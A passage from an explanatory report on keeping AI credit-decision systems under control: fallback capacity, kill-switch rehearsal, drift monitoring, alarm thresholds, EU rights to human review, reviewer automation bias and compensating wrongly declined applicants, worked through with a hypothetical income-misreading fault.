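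After ten days the backlog is 10 × (2,000 − 1,200 − 500), or 3,000 applications. If staff work through them in order at 500 a day, a new applicant whose case needs a person waits six working days. The lender can reverse this calculation to find out how long its fallback lasts. If it promises an answer within three days, the queue can't exceed 1,500 applications, and it reaches that length on day five. A continuity plan that lists only "manual processing" leaves out this limit.

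The same shortage arises in the partial stop described earlier, in which the model's approvals stand and staff review only its 800 daily declines. Staff still decide 500 a day, so the queue grows by 300 a day.

| Option | What it takes to hold the queue steady | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | 300 more decisions a day, 60 percent above current capacity | New people need training and access in advance |
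| Narrower intake | 300 fewer difficult applications a day | The lender turns people away |
| Reserve model | Automatic decisions on 300 of the 800 difficult cases | It may have the same fault |

If each loan officer decides 25 cases a day, the lender needs 12 more officers in addition to the 20 already on the work. Overtime could cover part of the gap for a few days. Borrowing people from other departments is more realistic, if they practise on real files beforehand.

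Narrowing the intake is quick and needs no new staff, but the lender has to choose carefully whom it turns away. If it cuts all kinds of application equally, it must refuse 750 a day to take 300 off its staff's workload, because rules would have settled the other 450. If it cuts only the difficult ones, it may shut out mainly the self-employed or recent immigrants, whose files fit the rules badly, and that could amount to discrimination. Turning away new customers who apply through brokers might be fairer, depending on who they are.

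A reserve model preserves the most service and costs the most to maintain. It doesn't have to be as good as the main model, since it can decide the clearer cases and leave the rest to staff. The FSB draft describes a retail lender that plans to run a new machine learning model alongside its older, non-AI model and compare the results. That lender gets a reserve at little extra cost, because the old model already receives live data every day. The old model still needs upkeep, because its results will get worse if customers change and nobody adjusts it.

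The calculation also depends on two assumptions that the lender should check. The first is that the rules are good enough. The lender can test them on last year's applications, and if they wrongly decline more than 60 of the 1,200 applications a day, the fallback refuses more people by mistake than the faulty model did. The second is that the 500 decisions staff can make each day are all available for new applications. After a fault, the lender also has to re-examine old ones. If the fault ran for 20 days, the wrong declines are among 16,000 refusals, and checking them all would occupy the same staff for 32 days. Unless the lender can narrow the search, it needs separate people for that work.

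### Why a reserve may fail together with the model

A backup protects the lender only against faults that it does not share with the main system. If the income feed delivers wrong figures, a second model that reads the same feed will misjudge the same applicants, and so will simple rules that use income.

Suppose two models each fail on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If half of each model's failures come from a shared data feed, both fail on about one day in 200, which is 50 times as often. A manager who stops the main model because it has failed then faces about a 50 percent chance that the reserve has failed too, compared with 1 percent if the failures were independent.

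A shared supplier can also cause the main and reserve models to fail together. The lender might buy them from different vendors, but both could still run on the same AI engine or cloud service. If developers train the reserve to reproduce the main model's past decisions, it also learns the mistakes in them, even if the two models run on separate equipment.

Lenders can rarely afford a completely independent fallback, and one with entirely separate data would probably be less accurate. The lender can use the dependency list to target the separation that matters most. For each item that feeds the main model, someone should check whether the fallback would still work without it. A fallback that needs only the application form and the lender's own payment records would keep working during a fault at the credit bureau. It would have little data on new customers, but their applications could go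 to staff.

### Saving a version to return to

Rolling back to an earlier version may restore service faster than any fallback, provided the lender has saved everything that version needs to run. This includes the model's parameters, the decision threshold, the fixed rules, the code that prepares the data and the versions of the underlying software. For a generative system, it also includes the prompts, the permissions and the exact release of the supplier's model. The lender should store the copy where the live system cannot overwrite it.

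To check the copy, the lender can save a few hundred past applications with the approved version's results, then run them through the restored version. If the results differ, something is missing from the copy. Before the first launch, the new model has no earlier version, so the lender should preserve the system it is about to replace. Rollback does not fix a bad data feed or a fault that the older version also has.

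### Settling the supplier's duties

When the lender buys its model, much of this preparation depends on the contract, and so does the power to take the system offline. Duffus and May observe that older software agreements typically don't grant that power.

The supplier should announce material changes to the model early enough for the lender to test them. The lender should also be able to keep using the previous version during testing, because otherwise it cannot roll back.

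The supplier should report errors promptly, including those it finds at other customers. Duffus and May would also require it to pass on complaints that suggest a problem with the AI, which matters when the supplier contacts the bank's customers directly, as in debt collection. Where the supplier operates an agent, Mayer Brown suggests that the parties may limit compensation to serious breaches while still requiring reports of actions outside the agent's authority. This compromise is reasonable because small breaches are often the earliest warning of a problem.

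National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate the use of a supplier's system among the points the OCC raises. Another National Law Review article on the framework recommends a contract addendum that also covers cooperation in investigations, audit rights, subcontracted AI providers and liability for harmful actions. Whatever the contract provides, the lender should be able to cut the connection itself, without waiting for the supplier.

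The notice period for ending the service should be at least as long as the lender needs to replace it. If the supplier can end the service on three months' notice and a new model takes six months to buy and validate, the lender has to rely on its fallback for the other three. Using that fallback, the lender would break its three-day promise within a week.

The law firms present these terms as their own advice, not as OCC requirements, and large suppliers may refuse them. According to the FSB draft, a firm whose supplier will not give enough information can test the system more before launch, confine it to low-risk work at first, and supervise it more closely. Contractual indemnities can cover some of the cost of a failure, but they do not help an applicant who needs an answer within days.

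### Rehearsing the stop

In a tabletop exercise, the people involved talk through an invented incident. It takes a morning and puts no customer at risk. It can show that two managers each thought the other was responsible for the final decision, or that nobody has the supplier's emergency number. Discussion alone won't uncover an expired password, a queue that loses applications, or staff who decide 350 cases a day when the plan assumes 500.

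A live test switches the system off and moves the work to the fallback. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." Meghji warned in the same article that taking a system offline without a fallback is itself an operational incident. Both are right, so firms should test in stages. Staff first talk through the plan, then try it on a copy of the system, and finally stop the live system at a quiet hour with extra staff at hand.

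The introduction of a new system is a good time to rehearse a stop. If the lender starts by sending the model a tenth of its applications, a stop affects only 200 people a day. This pilot shows whether the switch and the queue work, but it is a poor test of staff capacity because only about 80 cases reach staff. To test capacity, the lender can give its officers 800 old applications on an ordinary day and count how many they finish.

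The fault chosen for the rehearsal matters as much as the setting. An outage is a poor choice because everybody notices it. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to plan for incorrect operation as well. Ready-made scenarios may not cover this. The FSB draft mentions a British scenario library that added AI to its 2026 edition, but the example in the draft is of criminals using AI to create false staff accounts. The lender will probably have to write its own scenario, in which the system keeps running but makes errors that are easy to miss.

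It could make the test copy read some weekly wages as monthly income, so that about 60 of the day's 800 declines become wrong. The copy receives recorded applications and sends no letters. The organisers don't tell the operator when the fault will start, because a warning would make the time to notice meaningless. An observer notes the clock at each step, here with invented results:

| Event | Clock | Interval |
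|---|---|---|
| Organisers inject the fault | 9:00 | |
| Operator notices it | 11:30 | 150 minutes to notice |
| Operator decides to stop | 12:10 | 40 minutes to decide |
| Model stops deciding | 12:15 | 5 minutes to stop |
| Fallback starts giving answers | 14:15 | 120 minutes to restore service |

In real operation, this fault would have caused six wrong declines an hour, or about 20 before the stop, and 400 applicants would have waited during the two hours without service. A faster switch could save five minutes at most, so the lender should spend its money on monitoring and on the handover to the fallback. It knew this only because it measured the intervals separately.

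Suppliers should take part in rehearsals where the stop depends on them, and the FSB draft suggests joint scenario tests. A yearly rehearsal is a reasonable minimum, with another after any change of supplier, fallback or key staff.

### Evidence an auditor should ask for

An auditor who asks whether the firm has a kill switch will hear yes. The records give a better answer:

- the dependency list, with the date when someone last compared it with actual connections
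- the document that grants the power to stop, the current rota, and proof that each deputy can log in
- the written conditions, and the occasions when staff met one and decided against a stop
- the capacity calculation, with measured figures for the rules and the staff
- the result of restoring the saved version and running the stored applications through it
- the supplier contract, alongside the notices of changes and incidents that the supplier has really sent
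- the rehearsal log, with times taken from the systems, the fault used, and the names of those who knew in advance
- the defects each rehearsal found, who had to fix them, and the date of the retest.

The auditor should repeat at least one step independently, for example by ringing the on-call number on a Sunday. The auditor should also be suspicious of a log in which every rehearsal went perfectly, because the faults were probably too easy or the staff knew about them in advance.

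## Detecting an error and choosing the response

In the invented rehearsal, most of the time before the stop passed before anyone noticed the fault. In live use, when nobody is expecting a test, noticing can take weeks. Suppose the same fault, weekly wages misread as monthly income, occurs in live use and causes 60 wrong declines a day. Several kinds of evidence could reveal it, some within seconds and others only after a year.

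### Broken inputs

The first sign of an error usually comes from the data feed. Software can check each application within seconds for missing fields, impossible values and changed formats. These checks catch a feed that has stopped or has started to send incomes in cents, but they miss wrong values that look plausible. For example, a weekly wage of $700 recorded as monthly income passes a simple range check because a part-time worker could earn that much in a month. To catch this error, the lender has to compare the recorded income with other information, such as the payments into the applicant's bank account.

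### Shifts in applicants and scores

After a day or so, the lender has enough applications to compare their mix of incomes, debts and scores with the mix in the data developers used to build the model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes such comparisons as an early check, because a bank typically waits 12 months to find out which customers default.

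A firm has to investigate a shift in the data to find out what caused it. For example, a model might treat more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's file for marketing purposes, every potential customer has one more enquiry, and the model rates many of them as riskier although their ability to repay has not changed. The opposite can happen in debt collection, where rising prices make it harder for customers to pay while the mix of customers looks stable.

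Averages can also hide changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that if one change raises the estimated risk and another lowers it, the average may not move, and an analyst who watches only the average will wrongly conclude that nothing has happened. The lender could miss its fault this way if the fault began in the same week as a campaign that attracted safer applicants.

### The population stability index

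Banks most often measure these shifts with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of current applicants (the actual share) with its share when developers built the model (the expected share):

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band can never lower the index, because when its actual share is below the expected one, both factors are negative and their product is positive. Suppose the lender has four bands, each with an expected share of 25 percent:

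| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 25% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.105 |

The index has no direction. It would be 0.105 whether band 4 held the riskiest applicants or the safest.

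By custom, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may require the bank to rebuild the model. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who used them in an example without linking them to a particular size of shift or number of customers. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use them without reference to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. The thresholds also vary. For example, Minitab's documentation for its statistics program, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, treats 0.2 as a severe difference.

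The number of customers matters because small samples vary by chance. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 borrowers in ten bands with no change in the population, the index reached 0.25 in about 24 percent of trials. With 500 borrowers it almost never did, even after a moderate shift. They treat both results as evidence against fixed thresholds, but the second is weaker evidence because the shift they chose had a true index of 0.1, and an accurate measurement of 0.1 ought to stay below 0.25.

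The lender has 2,000 applications a day, so chance affects the index much less. If the population has not changed, the index averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of applications. For the lender that is 3/2,000, or 0.0015, and chance alone would push the index above 0.006 on only about one day in 100. For an unchanged population, the index falls as the sample grows, although Minitab describes it as tending to rise.

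The lender's fault can leave the index unchanged. Suppose one band covers estimated risks from 6 to 12 percent, and the decision threshold is 8 percent. A fault that raises the estimated risk of 60 applicants from 7 to 9 percent turns their approvals into declines, but they all stay in the same band, so no band's share of applicants changes. This is one reason to test the ungrouped data as well, as du Pisanie and colleagues advise.

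If the misread wages instead push all 60 applicants into the next band, the two bands' shares go from 25 percent each to 22 and 28 percent. The index is then about 0.007, less than a tenth of the lower customary mark. A lender that set its limit at 0.006, based on its own volume, would get an alarm on most days. But it would also get alarms for harmless changes, such as a holiday weekend that brings in younger applicants.

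Potgieter and colleagues propose deciding how large a shift the bank can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any band, and then testing whether the actual shift exceeds it. This is better than using an inherited threshold because managers can discuss what a five-point shift would mean for their business. A five-point tolerance would still miss this fault, which causes a shift of only three points.

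### Overrides, complaints and differences between groups

Where staff review a model's answers, their overrides are another signal of possible errors. For AI agents, the FSB draft suggests investigating when reviewers approve everything, because they may have stopped checking, and when they override in large numbers, because the system may be performing badly. The hypothetical lender sends its declines automatically, so it has no overrides to count and has to rely on complaints.

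Suppose a lender usually receives eight complaints a day about refusals, and a fault in its AI system adds three. A single day with 11 complaints is unremarkable. Over ten days, the lender would receive about 110 complaints instead of 80, which would rarely happen by chance, but by then it would have wrongly declined 600 people. Staff can detect the fault sooner by reading the complaints than by counting them. If three people write on the first day that the lender got their income wrong, staff already have a lead. But most people who are refused never complain, and they usually can't tell whether the refusal was wrong.

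Comparing groups of customers can reveal faults that don't show up in overall figures. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Management and Monitoring* mentions false positive and false negative rates as a way to check important AI models for unfairness. In lending, a false positive is an applicant whom the model wrongly rates as a bad risk. The lender can compare approval rates straight away, but it can't measure the false positive rate directly because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

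A sound model would approve 1,260 of the day's 2,000 applications, or 63 percent, and the faulty one approves 1,200, or 60 percent. A three-point fall could have many causes. But suppose 200 of the applicants are paid weekly, and a sound model would approve 126 of them, also 63 percent. All 60 wrong declines are in this group, so its approval rate falls to 33 percent, which is hard to overlook.

A gap in lending outcomes between groups does not prove a fault, because incomes and debts also differ between groups. A sudden change in the gap is better evidence, provided the group is large enough. The lender also has to choose the right groups in advance. A lender that compares only men with women and older with younger applicants would probably miss a fault related to how often applicants get paid.

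### Defaults, and the errors they never reveal

The most direct test is to compare the model's estimates with what customers later did. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls this outcomes analysis and suggests considering a change to the model if errors persist beyond the bank's own thresholds. The test requires many loans and enough time to see whether customers default. If a lender approves 100 customers with a 5 percent average risk of default within a year, it should expect five defaults, but anywhere from one to nine could easily occur by chance.

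Waiting for repayment data would not reveal the lender's fault, because only people who receive a loan can default on it, and the fault affects people who did not get one. The lender could have excellent repayment figures for years while wrongly declining 60 people a day.

Staff can recheck a random sample of declines every day against payslips or bank statements. Of the 800 daily declines, 7.5 percent are wrong, so a sample of 20 would contain at least one wrong decline on about 79 percent of days. A loan officer decides about 25 cases a day, so one officer could recheck the sample in less than a day. The officer must use independent evidence, because anyone who relies on the same wrong income figure is likely to reach the same wrong answer. Similarly, according to the FSB draft, comparing models helps most when the second model uses different data or methods.

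### From the signal to the response

Once a signal looks serious, the lender has to limit the harm before it fully understands the cause. If the error is in one applicant's file and nothing suggests a pattern, correcting that case is enough. If there is a pattern, the choice is mainly between limiting the model's use and suspending it. Five considerations bear on this choice:

| Consideration | Favours limiting use | Favours suspension |
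|---|---|---|
| Severity | Applicants wait or pay slightly too much | Customers lose homes or wages |
| Spread | The lender can identify the affected group | Anyone may be affected |
| Reversibility | The lender can reopen the application | Money has gone to accounts it cannot reach |
| Speed of harm | A few wrong decisions an hour | Thousands of wrong actions a minute |
| Fallback | Too small to carry all the work | Tested, with enough capacity |

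These considerations can conflict, and when they do, the fact that an error is fast and irreversible should usually count for more than the fact that the fallback is poor. OCC examiners may also consider whether an action can be reversed, according to National Law Review.

The FSB draft describes a graded response, in which mild concerns may require only more testing and closer monitoring. More serious ones may require an overlay or restricting the model to lower-risk work, often only until the firm has dealt with the cause. An overlay suits an error that is about the same for everyone, such as risk estimates that are all one percentage point too high. It would work badly for the misread wages, because if the firm lowered every applicant's estimated risk enough to approve the 60, it would also approve many people who can't repay.

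Revision and retirement deal with the cause of an error, so they usually come after the lender has contained the harm. Retirement makes sense if the fault keeps coming back, if nobody can find its cause, or if a repair would cost more than a replacement.

### One more day of errors against one day without the model

With the model off, the lender uses rules to decide 1,200 applications a day, staff decide 500, and 300 join a queue. On the first day, suspension prevents 60 wrong declines and leaves 300 people waiting. Suspension is worthwhile if one wrong decline does more harm than making five people wait a day each.

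The harm from waiting then grows each day while the benefit stays the same. On the second day, 600 people are waiting and the lender again prevents 60 wrong declines, so ten people wait for each wrong decline prevented. On the fourth day, 20 do. If the lender considers a wrong decline as bad as 20 one-day waits, a full stop does more good than harm on each of the first three days, breaks even on the fourth and does net harm from the fifth. The lender should therefore review a suspension daily and use the first days to find extra staff or a safe way to restart part of the service.

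In practice, staff often don't know yet whether the alarm is real, and the fallback makes mistakes of its own. Stopping for the first day is better if:

(probability that the fault is real × 60) − wrong declines by the fallback > 300 / 20

With a flawless fallback, the lender should stop the system if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that the fault is real. If the fallback wrongly declines 20 people a day, that threshold rises to about 58 percent. The worse a firm's fallback is, the stronger the evidence it needs before stopping the system, and any errors continue while it waits for that evidence.

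Knowing whom the fault affects helps even more. The faulty model declines 134 of the 200 applicants who are paid weekly. Staff can decide up to 500 cases, so they can handle these 134 without a queue, and the other 1,866 answers go out as usual. The lender should keep sampling the remaining declines in case the fault affects more applicants than it thought.

The figure of 20 is a value judgement and cannot be derived from data. Managers should agree on it before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to meet the month's lending target.

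### Written triggers

The Central Bank of the UAE asks institutions to document the scenarios and criteria that would trigger retraining, recalibration, redevelopment or discontinuation of an important model. Its examples are a significant change in the input data and a change in the economy. Institutions should also review their fallback, such as human intervention or conventional processes. The guidance sets no numerical limits, which is reasonable because a suitable limit depends on the product and the number of customers.

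It usefully includes discontinuation, because without a written criterion for ending a model's use, a team can always propose another round of retraining. The Federal Reserve guidance lists overlays, adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as responses to a model that performs badly, but not suspension or retirement.

The lender's numerical triggers might look like this:

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
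|---|---|---|
| Income field | Missing in over 5 percent of an hour's applications | Automatic stop |
| Approval rate in a group of 200 or more | Ten points below its usual level for a day | Staff decide that group's declines |
| Daily sample of 20 declines | Two or more are wrong | Decision on a stop within an hour |
| PSI of the scores | Above 0.1 for a week | Validation, then a decision on retraining |
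| Repeated fault | Returns after two revisions | Decision on retirement |

The misread wages would set off the second trigger on the first day and the third trigger on almost half of all days. They would never set off the first or fourth trigger.

An automatic trigger is best when harm spreads faster than people can react and the signal has few innocent explanations. One such trigger is a circuit breaker, which is software that cuts off a system when a measure crosses a limit. National Law Review lists circuit breakers among the controls for AI agents in the OCC's framework. A person is better at judging an ambiguous signal, such as a falling approval rate in a week when the lender is advertising to students. But people can ignore alarms, as Knight Capital's staff did with early warnings. A useful compromise for declines is to have software hold the refusal letters for an hour while a person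 decides whether to send them. This delays applicants only briefly and prevents the error from reaching them.

### False alarms and thresholds that move

Suppose the lender runs 50 independent checks a day, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. There will be at least one false alarm on about 40 percent of days, or about 144 days a year. If real faults occur only twice a year, staff will soon learn that almost every alarm is false.

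The lender can match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, someone examines 20 more files, and two different kinds of alarm together lead to a decision on whether to stop the system. This is better than requiring the same check to fail on two days in a row. If the days are independent, that rule cuts false alarms to about two a year, but it also delays the response to a real fault by at least a day, adding 60 wrong declines. The days are rarely independent, since a holiday or an advertising campaign can distort a whole week.

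Frequent alarms also tempt managers to raise the threshold. Suppose the lender's alarm goes off whenever the overall approval rate falls by two points or more. The fault causes a fall of three points, the head of consumer lending blames the season, and the team raises the threshold to four. The alarm stops, and the fault can continue unnoticed for a year. A fault can also go unnoticed without anyone changing the threshold if the lender regularly replaces the expected figures with recent ones, because the faulty results gradually become the standard.

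Some thresholds are too strict, and the FSB draft says firms should review thresholds periodically and preferably set them before seeing the results, because a team that has already seen a bad figure can usually find a reason to accept it. The lender should therefore leave a threshold alone while an alarm is open. If the team wants to change it afterwards, it should have to show how the new limit would have performed on past faults and false alarms, and someone without a lending target should approve the change.

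## Correcting individual decisions and repairing the harm

Once the lender has contained a fault, it still has to reopen the cases it got wrong, including those of people who never complained.

### How a manual correction works

Suppose an applicant earns $700 a week, or about $3,030 a month, but the lender's system has recorded $700 a month. The model declines her application and she complains. Her complaint should go directly to a loan officer who can reopen the application. Sending it first to call centre staff who can only read her the refusal letter would delay the correction by a few days.

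The officer needs to see the figures the model received, the documents behind them, the estimated risk, the threshold and the main reasons for the result. A screen that shows only "declined, estimated risk 9 percent" gives the officer no basis for disagreeing. An officer who sees the payslip next to the recorded income can find the mistake in a minute.

If an input such as the applicant's income is wrong, the loan officer should correct it and run the model again, because the correct figure may still not support the loan. If the inputs are right but the model can't account for something relevant, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, the officer should change the decision directly. Officers need the authority to do both without asking the head of consumer lending, at least up to a stated loan amount. Above that amount, a second officer should have to agree, because the power to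 override also lets staff favour friends or turn away people they dislike.

The officer then records the original result, the new one, the evidence and the reason. A fixed list of reasons with a line for comments works better than comments alone, because staff can count the entries and spot patterns. The original result should stay on file in case of a dispute, and because developers may later train a model on these records.

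Firms most easily forget to update the other systems that hold the old result. A lender that reverses a refusal has to release the money through its payout system, tell the broker who sent the application, and include the new loan in its forecast of loan losses. It also has to correct the customer's record. If the record still shows a refusal in the past six months and the model uses that as an input, the withdrawn decision will count against her next application. A nightly comparison between systems will find applications that one lists as approved and another as declined. Without this check, the lender usually learns of the error when the customer calls again.

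All this is cheap for single cases. Even while the fault is running, one officer can handle a day's complaints before lunch.

### The right to a human decision in the EU

In the EU, an applicant can insist on a human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a European lender that issues 800 declines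 a day without human review is clearly covered.

The law was less clear about cases in which one firm calculates the score and another makes the decision. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

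The German court pointed out when it referred the case that this argument left her no way to get an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because SCHUFA made no decision, and the lender could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the finding that a low SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court also wanted to close the gap in protection. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm needs one of the exceptions even if no customer objects.

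Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The agency can correct a customer's score, but only the lender can reopen the loan, so the customer may have to complain to both. The case concerned a score that passed between two firms, but the court's reasoning looks at how much the score determines the outcome in practice. By that reasoning, a lender whose staff approve its own model's answers almost every time would have trouble arguing that a human made the decision.

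The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German provision on scoring qualifies as an exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts about that.

In February 2025 the CJEU dealt with the trade secret problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against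 the firm's interest in secrecy. Such explanations make the right to contest a decision much more useful. If an applicant who earns more than $3,000 learns that an income of $3,000 would have got her the loan, she will know that the lender has her income wrong.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Human review protects the applicant only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the automated decision. People tend to accept an automated answer and stop looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.

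The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, had 1,400 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

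These were experimental decisions with no real applicants. Discrimination is also unusually hard to spot from a single file, because each refusal can look reasonable even when the pattern across hundreds does not. The result is therefore strong evidence that case-by-case review won't catch a biased model. It is weaker evidence that reviewers would miss a wrong income figure, which a reviewer with a payslip can check.

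Medicine has better figures on errors that an expert could have seen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans by how suspicious they looked. Each scan came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
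|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these scans wrong. Loan officers' error rates will differ, because reading a scan involves more judgement than comparing two income figures. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably also built trust, but a live credit model builds far more because it can be right for months before a fault begins.

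According to National Law Review, the OCC's framework for examiners also requires more than token approval. A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt what the system does, and just clicking a button to approve it may not count as meaningful oversight. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, concludes that merely naming a reviewer may not be enough.

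Firms have a reason to name a human reviewer even if that person never changes a decision. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's example of risk tiers puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting one tier lower. A bank could add a reviewer who agrees with everything and claim the lower tier, which has lighter controls.

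The lender can't identify such a reviewer from overall accuracy. Of its 800 daily declines, 740 are right, so an officer who upholds all of them without reading is correct 92.5 percent of the time. The lender has to measure how many of the wrong declines its officers catch, which it can do by mixing in old cases with known errors. If officers catch 8 of 20, the measured rate is 40 percent, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 20 to 65 percent. Repeating the test every month narrows that range and shows whether officers are becoming less attentive.

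The design of a review screen can make reviewers more independent. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI suggestion, with 199 participants who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced blind agreement more than explanations of the AI's answer did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a firm that chooses its review screen by staff preference may well choose a bad one.

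Deciding first takes time, and the lender has too few officers to judge all 800 declines that way. It could reserve this method for complaints, the daily sample and large loans, and give officers the original documents in every case. It should also ensure that overriding the system takes no more effort than agreeing with it. Tired officers will agree if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification and a call to a manager.

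### Correcting a month of decisions

Suppose the lender finds the misread wages after 30 days. It has 24,000 declines on file and doesn't know which 1,800 are wrong.

The lender first has to establish the period the fault affected. It should start from the day the fault entered the system, which can be weeks before anyone noticed. Change logs may give the date. Staff can check it by comparing recorded incomes with the original documents for applications from before and after that date. The period ends when the last wrong decision went out, which may be after the repair if some applications were still in a queue.

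The lender then has to find everyone affected, including people whose applications were not declined. The same fault may have led the system to offer some people a smaller loan or a higher interest rate, and others may have given up after reading on the website that they were unlikely to qualify. A search for only the status "declined" would miss both groups.

There are three ways to go through the declines:

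| Method | Cases for staff | Working days at 500 a day | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every decline | 24,000 | 48 | Officers who catch the errors |
| Review declines of applicants on weekly pay | 4,020 | 8 | Nobody else being affected |
| Rescore everyone, review only changed results | 1,800 | 4 | The corrected model being right |

Reviewing every decline isn't necessarily the safest method, because officers may miss many of the errors. If they catch 40 percent, they will find 720 of the 1,800 wrong declines and miss 1,080, and they will decide no new applications for almost ten weeks. Reviewing the 4,020 cases is faster and lets officers concentrate on one field, the income, but it works only if the lender recorded how often each applicant gets paid.

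Rescoring is the fastest method. The lender runs all 24,000 applications through the corrected model, and officers review only those whose result changes. Its weakness is that an incomplete correction leaves some wrong declines unreviewed. Suppose the correction handles weekly wages but overlooks applicants paid every two weeks, who account for 300 of the 1,800 wrong declines. The corrected model declines these 300 again, so their result doesn't change and no officer sees them.

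Officers can guard against this by checking a random sample of the unchanged results against payslips rather than the stored income. If 300 of the 22,500 unchanged declines were wrong, checking 300 at random would find at least one error about 98 percent of the time. The check takes less than a day. Finding no errors would be reassuring but not proof that there are none, since the error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or about 220 people.

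The lender should combine the last two methods by rescoring everyone, reviewing the decisions that change, and sampling the rest, with extra cases from groups whose pay is irregular. To do this, it needs the original data as the applicant or employer supplied them. If it kept only the misread incomes, the corrected model would repeat the old answers. Steptoe suggests that banks consider whether they can identify the affected customers and reconstruct what the system did.

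### Deciding again and compensating

For each wrongly declined applicant, the lender has to determine whether a sound system would have approved the loan at the time, using the data as they stood on the day of the application. It also has to determine whether the applicant can afford the loan now, using current data. If it checks only current affordability, it will wrongly close the case of someone who has since lost her job. She may not be able to take on the loan, but the lender still owes her compensation for the original refusal.

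The lender should contact these people itself and offer the loan or the money. If it only invites them to apply again, many will not respond, especially those who have moved house or distrust the lender.

Compensation should put the applicant where a correct decision would have put her. Suppose she wanted to borrow $10,000 over three years at 9 percent and had to borrow it elsewhere at 14 percent. She pays about $342 a month instead of $318, or roughly $860 more over the three years. If half of the 1,800 did the same, the lender owes them about $770,000. The calculation is much harder for someone who went without the loan, couldn't replace a car and lost shifts at work.

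According to Legal 500, the OCC's framework mentions assessing harm individually. Doing this for 1,800 people can take months. A reasonable compromise is to pay everybody a fixed minimum immediately and let those with larger losses claim more. The lender will overpay some people who were hardly affected, but identifying them could cost more than the overpayment. The lender should handle urgent cases first, such as an applicant who will lose a house purchase at the end of the month.

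Credit files need correcting too. A lender's enquiry is usually recorded in the applicant's file, and someone who is refused will often apply elsewhere, which adds more enquiries. Other lenders' models may count these against her, so the first lender's mistake can hurt her applications to companies that had no part in it. The lender should ask the credit bureaus to remove its own enquiry and give the applicant a letter she can show to others that explains the error. If she fell behind on other bills because of the refusal, the missed payments are harder to remove, since they did happen.

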